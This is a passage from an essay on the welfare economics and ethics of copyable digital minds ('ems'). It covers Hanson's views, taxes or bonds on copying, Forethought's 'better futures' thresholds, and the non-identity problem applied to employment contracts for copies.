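- War, disease or some other disaster regularly cuts the population. This keeps the survivors' incomes up by killing everyone else.

One analogy in the discussion under Dai's list is between a clan and a body. The cells in a body could keep dividing until they ran out of food, but chemical signals make them stop, and the immune system destroys most of those that don't respond. A clan might restrain its members in a similar way. Hanson suggested in 1994 that some clans would decide centrally how many copies to make, to keep their price up. That would work for a clan with a skill nobody else could match, but it would be harder for a clan of very good contract lawyers with several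 close rivals.

Total welfare depends heavily on how well clans succeed. Peter McCluskey, reviewing Hanson's book, expects ems to restrain wage competition to some extent and asks whether wages would be 50% or 1% above subsistence. He thinks Hanson hints at 50%. If bare subsistence is exactly neutral, the original model gives an income of $1.50 and 73% of the highest possible total welfare with the 50% margin, but an income of $1.01 and less than 3% of that welfare with the 1% margin.

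### Taxes, bonds and permits

If politicians have to act, Hanson would prefer a tax on copies to a ban, with the money going to those who would otherwise lose out. He admits that, per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

Suppose that in the model subsistence costs $1.50 a day and each em pays a tax of $1.22 a day. Copying stops when income before tax is $2.72, which gives exactly the number of ems that is best on the total view. But each em still lives on $1.50, so the ems' total welfare is 1.49 trillion, well below the 2.70 trillion they would have without the tax. The government collects $4.5 trillion a day, which would come to about $450 each if it were shared among 10 billion humans. If the government instead paid it back equally to every em, new copies would qualify too, and copying would start again. Shulman and Bostrom raise this problem for a universal basic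 income, which would fall towards the running cost of a digital mind if fast-multiplying minds could claim it.

Shulman and Bostrom discuss two kinds of rule that would avoid this. The state could issue a fixed number of permits, or it could require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond large enough to meet the copy's needs. An advantage of the bond is that the money stays with the copy. Some people think such rules violate a right to reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom reply that if humans could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, human societies would surely restrict that too, and nobody would think the restriction was a prejudice against babies. The comparison is convincing as far as fairness goes, but both rules still need somebody to catch unlicensed copying.

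### Better than nothing, or as good as it could be

If nobody limits copying and ems end up on $1.05 a day, a totalist would judge this better than having no ems, even though it produces only an eighth of the welfare possible with the same resources. People who argue about whether the em world would be good are often comparing it with different alternatives.

For example, Caplan asked Hanson on Econlib (2016) to rate the Age of Em, Earth as it is, and an Age of Em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the questions to be about the value of the entire future, with 0 for the worst case and 10 for the best. He gave 2 to a future in which humans carry on without any AI until they die out naturally. He gave 5 to a future that reaches the em stage and so has a decent chance of continuing further, and 4.9 to the same future if biological humans die out a year later.

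Caplan replied, also on Econlib (2016), that he had "expected and feared" this. He thought human extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and that not even an infinite population of ems would make up for it. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified if he saw robots wipe out everyone he knows. In the comments, Hanson answered that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total is huge. He added that Caplan's horror makes sense only to people who think consciousness depends on having the right kind of atoms.

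Hanson's arithmetic is fair, but it doesn't really answer Caplan's objection. On these scores, an em era certain to kill every human within a year is still far better than humanity continuing alone, which Caplan finds monstrous. They disagree mostly because Caplan believes ems wouldn't be conscious. Without that belief, a very large future population could outweigh the loss of the humans on a total view, though people with strong loyalties to humanity might still refuse the trade, as Hanson allows in *On Disowning Descendants*.

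We can learn little from the scores about how ems would feel, because Hanson attributes the rise from 2 to 5 to the better chance that civilisation continues, not to the pleasures of em life. A 5 is also only halfway up the scale, so he rates the em world much better than one alternative but far from the best.

The moral philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making survival more likely. The next essay in the series, Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), gives an example in which the risk of extinction is 20% and surviving futures lose 90% of the value they could have had. Removing the risk of extinction would then gain 2% of the best possible value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much.

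To give such percentages a meaning, Forethought calls a future more than half as good as the best if we should prefer it for certain to a 50-50 gamble between the best future and near-term extinction. A "mostly-great" future has at least 50% of the value of the best feasible one, and a "near-best" future at least 90%. If we apply these thresholds to the total view in the fixed-income model, and treat the model's best outcome as the best feasible one, an em population is near-best when income is between about 1.8 and 4.6 times $z$, and mostly great when it is between about 1.3 and 14.6 times $z$. Free copying therefore gives a mostly-great outcome if it stops at $1.50, but falls far short of one if it stops at $1.05.

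Making too few ems would be a smaller mistake than making too many. Making half the ideal number gives 85% of the best total, while making twice the ideal number gives 61%.

Real futures can also go wrong in other ways. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at any one time, with no war and very little suffering, and argues that even this might miss most of what is possible. It might be far too small, if the total view is right and other galaxies are within reach. Digital minds might enjoy their lives but be much worse off than they could easily have been, or it might be wrong to own them however content they are. Giving them full voting rights could also be a mistake, if their numbers let them take over and something about human values is especially important. Forethought suggests treating a future's value as the product of many such factors,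 so a future that scores 80% on each of five factors would have only 33% of the possible value.

This standard is demanding. Anyone who rates the common-sense utopia at 33% should prefer an even gamble between extinction and the best future to the certainty of that utopia. Forethought admits that such gambles aren't intuitively appealing. Many people will take their unwillingness to gamble as evidence that the utopia is worth more than 33%, and they aren't obviously mistaken. For ems, it is enough to draw the more modest lesson that showing their lives are worth living tells us whether to prefer the em world to an empty one, but not how to run it when shorter hours or fewer copies might be possible with little loss.

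A compromise can sometimes do well by several standards at once. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99% of resources to digital minds that are very good at turning them into well-being, and 0.01% to humans. In the model, the best total is proportional to resources, so a totalist loses only 0.01%. Humans might get more than 90% of what they could want, because the economy would be so large that a ten-thousandth of it would make them very rich. An averagist benefits much less, because the averagist objects to the number of ems rather than their share of the resources.

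### Whether creating a good life can be wrong

An outcome can be good even if someone acted wrongly to bring it about. Suppose an employer will pay for another copy of Ines only under a contract that bars the copy from ever leaving her job. The copy's life will be hard but worth living, and she wouldn't exist without the contract. If she complains, the employer can say he hasn't harmed her.

Philosophers know this as the non-identity problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that who comes to exist depends on tiny details of when and how parents conceive, which Gregory Kavka called the "precariousness" of existence. Parfit's example is a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now and gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child. The child she has can't say that waiting would have been better for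 it, yet most people think she had a strong reason to wait.

Kavka's own case is closer to the employer's. In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), he imagines a society where slavery is legal. A couple who don't want children accept $50,000 from a slaveholder to have a child who will be his slave, and they spend the money on a yacht. The child's life is worth living on the whole. Almost everyone thinks the couple did something terrible, but it is hard to say whom they made worse off.

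Copying changes the problem because a human child conceived a month later is a different child, whereas Ines's file is the same file whenever someone runs it. An employer who starts a copy of her with 12-hour days could have started the same file with 8-hour days, and it is natural to say that the same copy would then have been better off. So the copy often has an ordinary complaint about her treatment. The employer's excuse works only if he would have made no copy, or copied somebody else, if he had been required to offer better terms.

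Overpopulation is only partly a case of the non-identity problem. In the fixed-income model, the last trillion ems have good lives, so they can't complain that they exist. But they make the ems who would have existed anyway poorer, and those ems can complain about that.

Where the excuse does work, one answer is to compare outcomes regardless of who is in them. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This explains why the girl should wait. It also implies that an employer with hardware for one em should copy whoever would have the better life. But it doesn't apply to the slave child, because the couple's alternative was to have no child. On the total view, the child's life counts in favour of the contract. With a critical level above the child's welfare, the life would count against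 the contract, but only because it is poor, so a slave's life that went very well would not count against it.

Chambers, in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem*, distinguishes two other strategies, one of which is to argue that people can wrong someone without harming them. For example, the child has a right not to be a slave, and the couple have sold that right in advance. The usual objection is that the child might be glad to exist and so would waive the right. But people can be glad of the results of an injustice without excusing it, so being glad to exist isn't the same as giving up a right. Ems make the objection stronger, because Ines can agree to the terms beforehand, and the copy will remember agreeing. That consent matters less than it seems to if investors chose Ines because she would agree to anything.

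The other strategy is to argue that creating someone can harm them if it puts them in a bad condition, even if the rest of their life makes up for it. Chambers notes that this needn't imply that people should stop having children, but it does cast doubt on the idea that life is a gift. Anyone who argues this way has to explain why slavery counts as a harm and the ordinary pains of a human childhood don't, or they will end up close to Benatar's position.

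Kavka thought the couple's fault lay in how they treat the act of creating a person. He extended Immanuel Kant's rule against using people merely as means, so that it also forbids bringing people into existence merely as means. This is a promising account of what is wrong in the yacht case. The rule condemns an employer who doesn't care what happens to a copy beyond her output, but not the whole em economy, where most copies exist because somebody wants the work done. An employer can want the work done and also make sure that the copy has time off, honest terms and a way out, just as many farmers have had children partly because they needed help, and loved them as well.

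Someone could also accept the conclusion and say that the couple did nothing wrong to the child. Even then, the excuse covers only the decision to create someone. Once the copy of Ines is running, the employer can let her go at any time, and she would be better off if he did. He can't justify keeping her by saying that she wouldn't exist otherwise, just as parents can't use that reason to keep an adult child at home.

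If courts refuse to enforce such terms, employers will probably make fewer copies, and some good lives will never happen. A defender of the contract could give this as a reason to enforce them. But even a totalist has no reason to regret the missing copies if em incomes are in the range where lives are worth living and there are still too many ems.
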